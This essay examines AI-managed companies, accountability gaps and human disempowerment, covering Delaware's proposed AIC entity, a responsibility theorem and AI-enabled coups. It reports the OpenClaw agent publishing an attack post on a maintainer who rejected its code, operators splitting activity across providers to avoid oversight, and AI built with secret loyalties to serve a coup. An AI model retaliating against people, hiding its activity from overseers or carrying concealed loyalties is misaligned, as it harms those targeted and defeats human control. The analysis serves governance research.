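Delaware may soon allow companies managed by AI agents. More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have registered there, so other places may copy it. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), by John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, sets out the plan. Nay founded Norm Ai, a company that encodes law into AI systems, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

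An artificial intelligence company, or AIC, could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would have a single member, a person or another organisation, who must keep it adequately capitalised. The member would be liable for the AIC's debts only if the member failed to keep it adequately capitalised or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. An AIC could operate only in a trial scheme, and a committee that includes the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would have to admit it first. It would have to log its activities and tell the people it deals with that it is a test entity. Officials could suspend an AIC, revoke its authorisation or ask a court to dissolve it.

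So the plan contains most of the ways to withhold power from an organisation, but fewer ways to share it. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) notes that an AIC would need no board, executives or employees. It would have no board seats to give to workers or customers, and its single member would not have to outvote or persuade other owners. Outsiders might not see much either, as Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that the draft would exempt many of the records that AICs submit to regulators from the state's freedom of information law.

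As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill, and Delaware's legislature will not return until January 2027. The draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would need the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house. Argentina's government sent its Congress a comparable bill in May 2026, for a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders are optional. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous form of this corporation would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

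Other legislatures are moving the opposite way. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve American states since 2022 that would deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-conscious or do something related. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, November 2026) also counts at least four states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. Oklahoma's House approved such a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March (*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). In September, a Kentucky legislator proposed one that would also stop defendants from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

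A ban on personhood for AI does not necessarily prevent AI-run companies, because the legal person is the company and the AI agent is only its manager. Hoel and Aguirre worry about this route because it would in practice give the agent much of what a corporation has. Ohio's House Bill 469 covers this case more directly than a ban on personhood does. According to the Ohio Legislature's analysis, the bill would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as officers, directors or managers, and would attribute any assets to the person responsible for the system.

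### No soul to damn, no body to kick

The American legal scholar John Coffee titled a 1981 article on corporate punishment after an old complaint that a company has "no soul to damn, no body to kick". Courts cannot imprison a company or collect more from it in fines than it owns.

Suppose an AIC holds $100,000. Without any instruction from the owner, its agent earns $50,000 by breaking a consumer protection rule, and the company promptly pays that money out to the owner. A regulator has a one in ten chance of noticing. A fine would have to exceed $500,000 to make the violation unprofitable on average, but the company can lose only the $100,000 it has left. Its expected loss is therefore $10,000, and the owner ends up $40,000 better off on average. The exception for wilful violations might not help, because the owner did nothing wilful.

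Ordinary companies have the same problem, but they also employ people. Fasken reports the critics' argument that much deterrence comes from the risk that managers will lose their jobs, reputations or freedom, and that managers also have consciences. An AIC might have no such managers. The law also often judges a company by what its people knew and intended. Fasken says the draft tries to replace this with presumptions about the AI's knowledge, but the effect of these presumptions is uncertain.

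The simplest reply is to raise capital requirements. If the company in the example had to keep more than $500,000, a fine could make the violation unprofitable. But officials must set the amount before they know what the agent will do, and the worst harms may cost far more than any company would set aside. Fasken notes the fear that local governments and taxpayers would pay the rest.

Compulsory insurance can cover larger losses while tying up less money. It can also improve conduct if insurers charge more for badly controlled agents or refuse to cover them. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports that Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center has proposed industry-funded insurance pools for autonomous agents that nobody can trace to a person. Such a pool would compensate victims, but careful developers would be paying for careless ones unless those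 running it could tell them apart.

The charge that an AIC would shield its owners is harder to answer. The law professor David Hoffman is concerned about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state is trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. Her reply has some force, because a victim who knows which company to sue, and that it must hold capital, is better off than someone harmed by an anonymous agent. But most businesses that deploy an agent today are already liable with everything they own. Moving the same agent into an AIC with modest capital would leave their victims worse off.

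When courts look past a company to its owners ("piercing the corporate veil"), it is usually because the owners have abused the company or left it without adequate funds. Delaware's exceptions for fraud and undercapitalisation would put a similar rule into statute. But the member behind an AIC can itself be a company, so a claimant who gets past the AIC may reach only another company with no assets. Fasken raises the possibility of requiring a guarantee from a parent company with real assets. This would protect victims well but remove much of the owner's reason for using an AIC.

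## The view that beyond some point no one can be held accountable

Hannah Arendt, a German-born American political theorist, called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" in *On Violence* (1970). Older theories classified governments by whether one person, a few, the best or the many ruled, but she argued that in an intricate system of offices, none of these can be held responsible. She considered this the worst kind of tyranny, because a tyrant is a ruler who doesn't have to account for what he does, and in a bureaucracy there is nobody who could even be asked to.

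The claimant in the benefits agency is in this position if the clerk, the contractor and the director can each truthfully say the decision was not theirs. Arendt did not think courts should accept such answers. She had reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), she argued that a court tries a person, not a system. If a defendant says he was only a cog, the court can ask why he became one and remained one.

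There is no point in asking an AI agent to answer for what it did. Pessimists add that once agents do enough of the work, asking the remaining people doesn't help either, however closely they oversee the agents. Two works from 2026 defend versions of this claim, one with a mathematical proof and the other with interviews and a case study.

### A theorem about feedback loops

The proof is in *The Accountability Horizon*, by Tibebu and Shemtaga (April 2026). They describe each AI agent with two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the share of the agent's behaviour that comes from its own policy rather than from what people want. Epistemic autonomy is the share of its beliefs that outsiders cannot infer. Compound autonomy is the product of the two, so an agent with an executive autonomy of 0.8 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.9 has a compound autonomy of 0.72. Compound autonomy is low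 if people direct the agent closely or can easily tell what it believes.

The theorem applies to mixed cycles, feedback loops in which at least one human and one AI agent influence each other's actions. The clerks and a drafting agent would form such a loop if the agent adjusted its drafts based on what the clerks had approved before.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then state four axioms that they think any legitimate way of assigning responsibility must satisfy. Let rᵢ be member i's share of responsibility for an outcome, cᵢ the effect of i's action on the chance of that outcome, and fᵢ the probability of the outcome given what i does and knows.

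| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only members who affected the outcome bear responsibility for it | If rᵢ > 0, then cᵢ > 0 |
| Foreseeability bound | A member's share cannot exceed the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome | rᵢ ≤ fᵢ |
| Non-vacuity | At least one member bears more than a trivial share | rᵢ ≥ t for some i, where t > 0 |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the whole | r₁ + r₂ + … = 1 |

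The result of a loop depends on how its members respond to one another, so predicting it requires predicting at least one AI agent that is partly unpredictable. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive from this that no member can foresee the result with a probability above 1 − L, where L is the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in the loop. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share of responsibility can exceed 1 − L either.

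A loop of n members can therefore carry a total of at most n(1 − L). They also argue that some outcomes depend only on the loop's members, so by the first axiom nobody outside can take on the remainder. Completeness requires the total to reach 1, which is impossible if n(1 − L) is less than 1, that is, if L is greater than 1 − 1/n. This argument does not use non-vacuity.

The paper's main example is a trading operation with ten human traders and compliance officers and eight AI trading agents. The smallest mixed cycle has three members, so the threshold for L is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. Each member can bear at most 1 − L of the responsibility. At L = 0.621, the three can bear up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which is enough to cover all of it. If the agents become somewhat more autonomous and L rises to 0.700, the three can bear only 0.900, which leaves no one to bear the remaining tenth. The autonomy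 figures are illustrative and do not come from a real trading desk.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 random collectives of humans and agents. They found a shortfall in every one above the threshold and in none below it. But they calculated the shortfall from the same formula that gives the threshold, so this result was almost guaranteed. As they acknowledge, the simulation tests only whether the model is internally consistent.

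If the theorem is right, audits and oversight boards cannot restore accountability above the threshold. An organisation would have to reduce the agents' autonomy, stop tying responsibility to what individuals caused and foresaw, or leave some responsibility unassigned. The threshold would also give legislatures a principled limit on how much autonomy to grant.

### Why the theorem proves less than it claims

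The axioms can fail without any AI. Suppose an official throws a lit firework into the agency's archive as a joke. It has a 5% chance of starting a fire, and it does. He alone caused the fire, but the foreseeability bound limits his share to 0.05, and nobody else can bear the other 0.95. Under these axioms, nobody can legitimately be held accountable for the fire, although almost anyone would readily blame him for all of it.

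The probability of a harm does not limit someone's share of the blame. Courts usually use foresight as a threshold. If a person should have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, he can be liable for all of it, even if it was unlikely.

The official is also a problem for the second half of the result, that a legitimate allocation always exists below the threshold. To prove this, Tibebu and Shemtaga give each member a share in proportion to their foresight. Such shares stay within the bound only if the members' foresight adds up to at least 1. They justify assuming that it does by appealing to a legal test of causation, but that test does not concern foresight. The justification also does not depend on how autonomous the agents are, so if it worked, it would work above the threshold too and contradict the theorem.

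The limit of 1 − L looks wrong as well. Someone can be unable to predict an agent without thinking a harm unlikely. The director may have no idea what the drafting agent will do with any given file and still be almost certain that some honest claimant will lose her payment this month. If the loop has two possible outcomes, harm and no harm, anyone's probabilities for them must add up to 1. The limit applies to both, because whoever changes the chance of one changes the chance of the other by the same amount. But at L = 0.7 neither probability can exceed 0.3, so they add up to at most 0.6. Tibebu and Shemtaga could avoid the contradiction by dividing the outcomes into many narrow types, each unlikely, but the shortfall would then depend on how finely somebody chose to describe the harm.

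The claim that nobody outside the loop affects its output is also doubtful. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe the trading operation as densely connected, so the other 15 traders, officers and agents presumably influence the three in the smallest cycle. In the benefits agency, the director who joined the contractor's flags to the clerks' approvals affects the outcome even if she never handles a claim. The proof leaves out people like her because it takes the structure of the loop as given. An article on AIhub similarly complains that citing a system's autonomy to explain a failure draws scrutiny away from human decisions about its training, permissions and deployment.

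Adding members to the loop makes accountability easier, the reverse of the problem of many hands, because the threshold is 1 − 1/n. It is about 0.667 with three members and 0.9 with ten. The trading operation at L = 0.700 could eliminate its shortfall by routing every decision through seven more people, which would raise the most its members can carry from 0.9 to 3.0. Non-vacuity would prevent this only if the minimum share were above 0.3.

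The theorem also sets too low a standard for one-way review. In another of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, 20 elected officials and staff review everything that four AI systems produce, but the systems receive no feedback from them in the same round of decisions. Because there is no mixed cycle, the theorem implies that accountability is always possible, however autonomous the systems are. By this standard, accountability is possible even when clerks approve batches of drafts without reading them, as long as the drafting agent doesn't learn from their approvals.

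*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) has a better test for this case, which is whether anyone has both authority over a decision (the formal right to make it) and capacity (enough time and information to reconstruct the reasons for it). The clerk has the authority but not the capacity. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes the same decline in medicine. If a model greatly increases the number of cases, the clinician is still nominally responsible but less able to exercise that responsibility. Capacity can decline this way without any feedback loop, and the agency could often restore it by sending each clerk fewer drafts.

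### How the law assigns responsibility without foresight

Under several ordinary legal rules, liability already extends beyond what a person could have foreseen. Under strict liability, a person must pay for certain harms even if they took every reasonable precaution. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. When several wrongdoers cause one indivisible harm, joint liability often lets the victim recover full damages from any one of them.

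Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint liability in support of completeness, because it leaves no part of the harm unassigned. But if three traders are each liable for all of a loss, their shares add up to three times the loss. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) rejects fixed shares altogether, on the ground that responsibility is "not a pie". Holding the director fully responsible need not reduce what the contractor has to answer for. The paper proposes "strict answerability", under which somebody always owes an account of any harm within the scope of their role.

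Tibebu and Shemtaga could reply that these rules give up the link between responsibility and individual foresight, which is one of the three options they offer. That is true, and someone who pays under strict liability may not deserve blame. But legislatures and courts chose that option for employers and keepers of dangerous animals long before AI. An organisation that crossed the threshold would therefore be in a position that the law already has rules for.

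They also grant that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. They associate this reading with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, though Western company law has a similar effect when it holds a firm liable without finding an individual at fault. Strictly, they would also have to relax the foreseeability bound, because it would still prevent anyone outside the loop from bearing a share of the responsibility.

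*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) keeps the requirement that the shares add up to 1 but adds a share for institutions. In the trading example, the missing tenth might go to the exchange or the regulator. The institution bears it only if it had the authority and capacity to close the gap but failed to, such as by setting standards or compensating victims. If no institution had that authority and capacity, still no one bears the tenth. The theorem's defenders can fairly point to such cases, but these cases arise because nobody gave an institution the job, and a legislature can assign it.

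The procedure for making a decision can itself create a responsibility gap. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes three factories that choose which lakes to dump waste into, where the combination of their choices may kill the fish. According to the paper, having all the factories decide at the same time is probably the worst procedure for making any of them individually responsible. The example involves no AI, but it suggests that changing who decides what in the benefits agency, and in which order, may make someone responsible where nobody was before.

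The theorem has drawn little published comment. Blanchette accepts it and says he reached the same result independently. He connects it to legal proceedings about criminal risk scores, algorithmic discrimination and medical decisions made with AI. He concludes that institutions should refuse to grant authority wherever they cannot justify attributing responsibility. This proposal does not depend on the theorem, and neither does List's similar condition for high-stakes systems.

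### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

The pessimists seem to have a real example in the case of Scott Shambaugh and the OpenClaw agent. In February 2026, the agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a minor speed improvement to Matplotlib. According to Willison (2026), the project had labelled the task a good first issue, and when Shambaugh rejected the change, the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

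Shambaugh investigated the agent in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent's activity records showed that it was active for 59 hours straight and published the attack, about 1,100 words long, eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward but stayed anonymous. (Nguyen and colleagues say "over a week", which appears to be a mistake.) In an account published by The Shamblog, the operator described a social experiment in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.

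The operator also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The text file that set the agent's personality included the description "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI.

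Even in the first case, the operator had told the agent not to ask before responding, and left it running for six days after the attack. That looks like ordinary carelessness, but the operator was unidentified.

It may have been possible to find the operator's name. Shambaugh found clues about the operator's location and background but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. He has called for rules that would make operators liable and their agents traceable, and would require online platforms to enforce them.

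In a second incident from the same affair, the news site Ars Technica ran a story about the attack containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the story, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh observes that readers knew whom to be unhappy with and how to put pressure on the site. AI produced false statements about him in both incidents, but no one with a name and a reputation had to answer for those in the first.

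### Can accountability be impossible regardless of effort?

Nguyen and colleagues (August 2026) argue that the problem in this case goes beyond failing to identify who is responsible. They define "constitutive unaccountability" as an arrangement in which no available actor is capable of answering to a forum. They borrow the philosopher John Searle's idea that some roles exist only because institutions create them. For example, knowing a lot about business doesn't make someone a company director, because an institution has to confer the position. They argue that being accountable is a similar status, which institutions give only to those they expect to justify their conduct and face consequences. On this view, accountability is impossible, not just difficult, in an arrangement where nobody can hold that status.

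To find out when this happens, they drew up 20 conditions from their 15 papers and 27 interviews, originally conducted for a broader project on AI accountability, and turned each condition into a diagnostic question. The questions cover both the system itself, such as whether anyone can explain its outputs, and the people around it, such as whether the developers know which standards apply to them.

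They then answered the 20 questions for OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's report and a security analysis, and found 17 of the conditions. They did not find people deferring to the AI system, claims that it was too complex to govern, or commercial pressure.

The most persuasive part of the argument is that the conditions reinforce one another. When several companies supply parts of a system, each keeps some information to itself, which makes the system harder to understand and therefore harder to supervise as it runs, so a reform aimed at only one condition may achieve little. In Shambaugh's case, the operator was unknown, and other programmers and online commenters became the forum. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent.

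Papers and interviews can show only which obstacles to accountability people have met or expect to meet. To show that accountability is impossible, they would have to rule out every arrangement that might produce it, including those nobody has tried. For example, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the law could not reach the actor in the OpenClaw case, partly because nobody had invoked a legal remedy. The lack of a lawsuit doesn't show that one would have failed.

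The count of 17 is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Some of their answers rest on features common in open-source software, such as hundreds of contributors with no designated owner and a licence that disclaims liability, so an ordinary program with no AI might meet several of the conditions. They acknowledge that OpenClaw is the most autonomous publicly documented system of its kind, so the high count may partly reflect their choice of case.

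They qualify their claim in ways that bring them closer to the optimists than the word "constitutive" suggests. They place the conditions on a continuum. Organisations can remove some with existing measures, such as assigning responsibilities clearly. Removing most would require new rules or different incentives, which those who benefit from the current arrangement may resist. They consider accountability conceptually impossible only where the actor entirely lacks the necessary capacities, as they think AI systems do. Even then, they write, governments can make people liable regardless of fault or restrict where anyone may deploy such systems. Schmitz and Bryson, who think identifiable people should answer for AI, could accept nearly all of this.

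So no effort can succeed on their account while the arrangement stays as it is, but people may be able to change it. Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that transparency cannot help has a similar weakness. In their model, a tool that lets people infer more of an agent's beliefs lowers the agent's epistemic autonomy. If this brings the loop back below the threshold, they count it as a reduction in autonomy instead of a success for transparency. But much of the purpose of transparency is to make agents more predictable, and an organisation that achieved this would benefit equally under either description.

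Both arguments depend a good deal on whether anyone can still change the structure. An operator can switch an agent off, although a comment from the MJ Rathbun account argued that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions, whereas a boss can dismiss an employee. Shambaugh asked the operator to switch the agent off, and the account soon became inactive. That was easy because nobody depended on the agent. It would be much harder for the director of an agency with 2,000 drafting agents and too few clerks to replace them.

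## The view that a structure needing no one's cooperation cannot be refused

An agency that has handed most of its work to AI agents cannot easily switch them off, but it may no longer need its clerks. On the fourth view, this removes one of the oldest limits on power. When the agency depended on its clerks, they could stop a cruel or unlawful order by refusing to carry it out. If agents do the work, the agency will go on ending payments whether or not the clerks refuse. This could happen even if the director explained every decision to a tribunal, so the worry is separate from the loss of accountability.

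### Why rulers have needed obedience

Around 1550, the French jurist Étienne de La Boétie asked why so many people obey a tyrant who has only one body and two hands. He argued in the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that the tyrant's power consists of their service, so he would fall if they stopped serving. They rarely stop, partly because many of them profit. La Boétie imagined half a dozen favourites around the tyrant, six hundred people who gain from serving the favourites, and six thousand more below those.

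David Hume made a narrower claim in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He wrote that a sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals but had to persuade his own guards. Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned the theory into practical advice in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He listed 198 methods, including strikes, boycotts and deliberate inefficiency by officials.

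In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin for the right-wing politician Wolfgang Kapp, and Germany's elected government fled. Senior civil servants refused Kapp's instructions, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down transport and utilities. He gave up after four days. But refusal had also helped him at the start, because army commanders declined to send their soldiers against the rebels. When a structure depends on people's cooperation, they can block its actions, including ones that should go ahead.

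### How many people have to refuse

A simple calculation shows how automation weakens this veto. The figures are illustrative. Suppose the benefits agency has N = 1,000 posts and needs K = 700 of them working to carry out an order. AI agents that always comply fill a of the posts, which leaves N − a human staff. If a share r of those staff refuse, N − r(N − a) posts are still working. The order fails only if that number is below K, which means that

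r > (N − K)/(N − a).

| Posts filled by agents | Human staff left | Share of staff who must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | More than 30% |
| 250 | 750 | More than 40% |
| 500 | 500 | More than 60% |
| 700 | 300 | Refusal cannot stop the order |

Stopping the order always takes 301 people, but as agents replace staff, fewer people are left who could refuse. The staff can lose their veto long before agents fill 700 posts. If 40% of the human staff would refuse, an agency with no agents has 400 refusers, enough to stop the order, but one with 250 agents has only 300, one too few. A director who can guess who would refuse needs only 100 agents, because replacing 100 of the 400 refusers also leaves 300.

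The calculation wrongly treats all posts as equal. Ten technicians who run the payment system might be able to stop the agency by themselves, and the German central bank mattered to Kapp far out of proportion to the size of its staff. So it matters which posts agents fill as well as how many. A government that wanted to keep refusal possible could leave people in the few posts it cannot operate without.

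### Loyal AI and coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to leaders who want to seize power. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems loyal only to him would not have to persuade anyone. After the coup, he could replace even the allies who had helped him. Power would be more personal than in La Boétie's tyranny, because the leader would not depend on the six hundred and the six thousand subordinates.

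Seizing power takes fewer people than using it. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In the calculation, K may be small for taking a capital and large for running a country. Kapp had enough people to take the capital but not to run the country, and loyal AI could have done the work of the people he lacked.

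Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because many people will push for systems that follow the law. But a leader's formal authority gives him a respectable reason to demand obedience. In one of their scenarios, a military under threat of war buys robots that developers have trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has settled which the robots should obey when the two conflict, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders.

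They also describe two routes that do not require a leader to demand loyalty openly. Developers could build a system with a secret loyalty, which appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. The head of an AI company might order such a loyalty and have each generation of systems pass it on to the next, until the military buys one. Alternatively, a few people might keep the best AI for themselves and use it to hack military systems, design weapons or plan a political campaign. Both routes would require AI far more capable than any available when they wrote in April 2025.

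In this argument, the person who holds power can still be identified, however he gets his loyal AI systems, so many of the usual remedies still apply if people adopt them early enough. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that militaries buy from several independent developers. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many such protections. But he could not change some of them alone, such as the terms on which a company sells its AI to the government.

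### States and firms that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can lose power without anyone seeking it. According to the paper, economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The paper gives more weight to a second reason, which is that economies and states depend on human work and thought. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and most consumers can spend because they work.

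If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff and close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. Wages then shrink as a share of the economy, and firms have less reason to make what people want. People might still live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have little say, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

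States would change in a similar way. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with much of the spread of public education and political rights. They compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which lives mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. Such a state can ignore most of its citizens because it does not need their taxes, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

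The comparison has exceptions. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remains one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo concluded in 2011 that oil and mineral wealth does not generally make countries less democratic over the long run, but Michael Ross, who reviewed the research in 2015, found that oil helps existing autocracies survive. If both are right, the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal, which is somewhat encouraging for democracies that do not yet depend on AI revenue.

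But the comparison with oil understates the problem in one respect, because oil states still need people in a way that an AI-funded state might not. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of Iran's exports, and the shah left the country within weeks. A state whose AI systems also did the work of technicians, soldiers and police would not be vulnerable to such a strike.

### Would voters let it happen?

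Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for a podcast in December 2025, found it hard to believe that voters in a country like the United States would give up hard-won political rights if no one had seized power. Hadshar agreed that they would probably keep the vote. In the future she described, parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to choose their candidates, and the candidates compete to promise the most to people without jobs. Voters are content and getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and what to invest in.

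That story has a small group at the top, whereas in the extreme version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument no human is in charge. Hadshar tentatively said that she expects powerful people to act strategically, and that this worries her more than impersonal forces do. She also thinks that AI could make it easier for large numbers of people to coordinate. That is probably the best reason to doubt that disempowerment would be gradual and unopposed. If AI systems do what their users ask, citizens can ask them what is happening and organise against it.

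Kulveit and colleagues reply that the systems people would use to resist are under the same pressures. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens, it solves the problem of lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state for their income just when the state has stopped depending on them. In a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit compares the usual response to a shell game. People say the state will correct the economy, and when asked what will correct the state, they point to something else.

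This is a fair complaint about anyone who relies on one institution to rescue all the others. But the rescue could still work, because institutions may weaken at different speeds. A legislature that still depends on human voters and taxpayers could restrict what firms automate, or give citizens shares in AI companies that a later government could not easily take away.

Handing work to AI does not make the loss permanent either. Writing about disempowerment in general, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss is permanent only if every realistic way of restoring people's influence disappears. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures in that direction, but their argument is mostly conceptual and does not estimate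 how strong the pressures are. They propose measuring them, for instance by tracking the share of GDP that AI produces and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

### Processes that continue whoever runs them

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had made a related argument four years earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). He describes processes that keep going no matter which people, firms or machines carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times, and the group still arrives. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to persuade one member to stay behind.

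Critch then tells several versions of a story about what he calls the production web. In one, companies automate their managers before their engineers, and in another they do the reverse. In a third, banks automate to keep up with their customers, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster. In every version, companies that trade mostly with one another gradually stop needing human staff or customers, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. Competition to produce more, faster, drives all three, so it makes little difference who automates first.

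The agency's contractor could similarly lower its threshold for flagging claims because a rival has promised the director bigger savings. The agency could dismiss the contractor, but its replacement would have won the contract by making the same promise. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, says that the roles in a market explain such outcomes better than the firms that fill them. The director would do better to change the payment terms, for example by deducting the cost of every successful appeal from the contractor's fee.

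Removing a holder of power can sometimes make a difference. Critch regards making individual AI systems safe, or shutting down a particular company, as valuable and arguably necessary, though he says such steps will not be enough. Some of these processes are good, such as the routines that keep certain hazardous organisations safe whoever is on shift.

Critics of the post asked why companies would drift away from human interests if each one's AI faithfully served its shareholders. Such an AI could warn the board about the drift. Critch answered that the board might tell it to stop checking in, because meetings slow the company down and its rivals have dropped them. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. The critics also argued that looking after people would cost a highly automated economy very little.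 Critch accepted this for the long run but thought companies that ignored human values could gain a decisive lead early on.

So his argument depends on companies failing to strike a bargain that most of them would want. Governments have often imposed such bargains. For example, a limit on working hours that binds all employers stops any of them from gaining an advantage by exhausting their staff. Such a rule is much harder to impose across countries, as Critch's third version illustrates, because a country that relaxes it can take business from those that keep it.

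### Suppliers and rivals who can still refuse

An agency that no longer depends on its staff still depends on whoever provides its models, computer chips and electricity. Suppose one company supplies all the agents in the illustrative agency and can switch them off. Once they fill more than 300 posts, the company can stop the order by itself, because fewer than 700 people remain to carry it out. With between 301 and 699 agents, either the company or a united staff can stop it. With 700 or more agents, only the company can.

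The veto therefore moves from many people to a few, who may be easier to pressure, bribe or replace. A government would find it hard to silence a thousand clerks, but it might need to win over only the supplier's chief executive. The supplier's engineers could also object, as could workers at power stations and chip factories, but only until AI and robots can do their jobs. Suppliers also differ in how fast their refusal takes effect. A company that runs the model on its own computers can cut the agency off at once, but a chip maker can withhold only the next delivery.

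Buying from several developers, as Forethought advises, protects the public from a supplier that wants power, but it also makes each supplier's refusal less effective. If two companies each supply half the agents, neither can stop the agency alone until agents fill more than 600 posts.

Hadshar raised a similar conflict in her interview with Qureshi. A well-intentioned company might secretly build its systems so that it could disable them if a government used them to seize power. Auditors searching for secret loyalties would find and remove this safeguard too. An openly agreed right to suspend service would avoid the problem, but a government planning a coup would know about it and could prepare.

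Competition between the owners of automated structures might also limit what any one of them can do. Hadshar observes that rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. If rivals survive, this is a good reason to doubt that one AI-backed ruler would last forever. But competition does little to protect people whom none of the rivals needs. States that compete for chips and electricity have no particular reason to compete for citizens, and in the production web, competition pushes people out.

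The agents might refuse, if their developers trained them to reject unlawful orders. The calculation assumed that they always comply. If agents fill 500 posts and all of them refuse, the order fails even if every human in the agency is willing to carry it out. Human clerks decide individually, but 500 copies of the same model would probably all refuse or all comply, so the outcome would depend heavily on how the developer had trained that model.

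## The view that agents can be built so that power can be limited and taken back

The fifth view is that developers could build agents that are easy to limit and stop, which could make a hybrid structure easier to control than an ordinary bureaucracy. A clerk who opens a claimant's file for one purpose can use it for another, and she remembers what she read. An agency can give an agent access to one file for ten minutes and record everything the agent does with it. Dismissing a clerk may take months of hearings, but the director can cancel an agent's access in a second.

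In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this control should come from systems outside the agent, which they call agent infrastructure. They compare these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, and training an agent to behave well to training drivers. A red light helps even where driver training has failed, though it doesn't make anyone a better driver.

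### How to delegate authority that people can take back

Each agent needs an identifier that leads to someone who can be held responsible for it. Chan and colleagues compare this to a number plate, which leads to a car's owner through a registry. A trusted intermediary could keep the person's name private and release it when, say, a court needs it. With such a system, Scott Shambaugh might have been able to pursue the operator of the agent that attacked him. Every running copy needs its own identifier, because two copies of one model can work for different people. If an agent creates sub-agents to do part of its work, their identifiers should lead back to it. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could also deter whistleblowers.

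*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an unregistered agent by planting a distinctive marker in text that it will read. The company that supplies the agent can then search its records for the marker and find the customer. This would not help with a model that runs entirely on its operator's computer.

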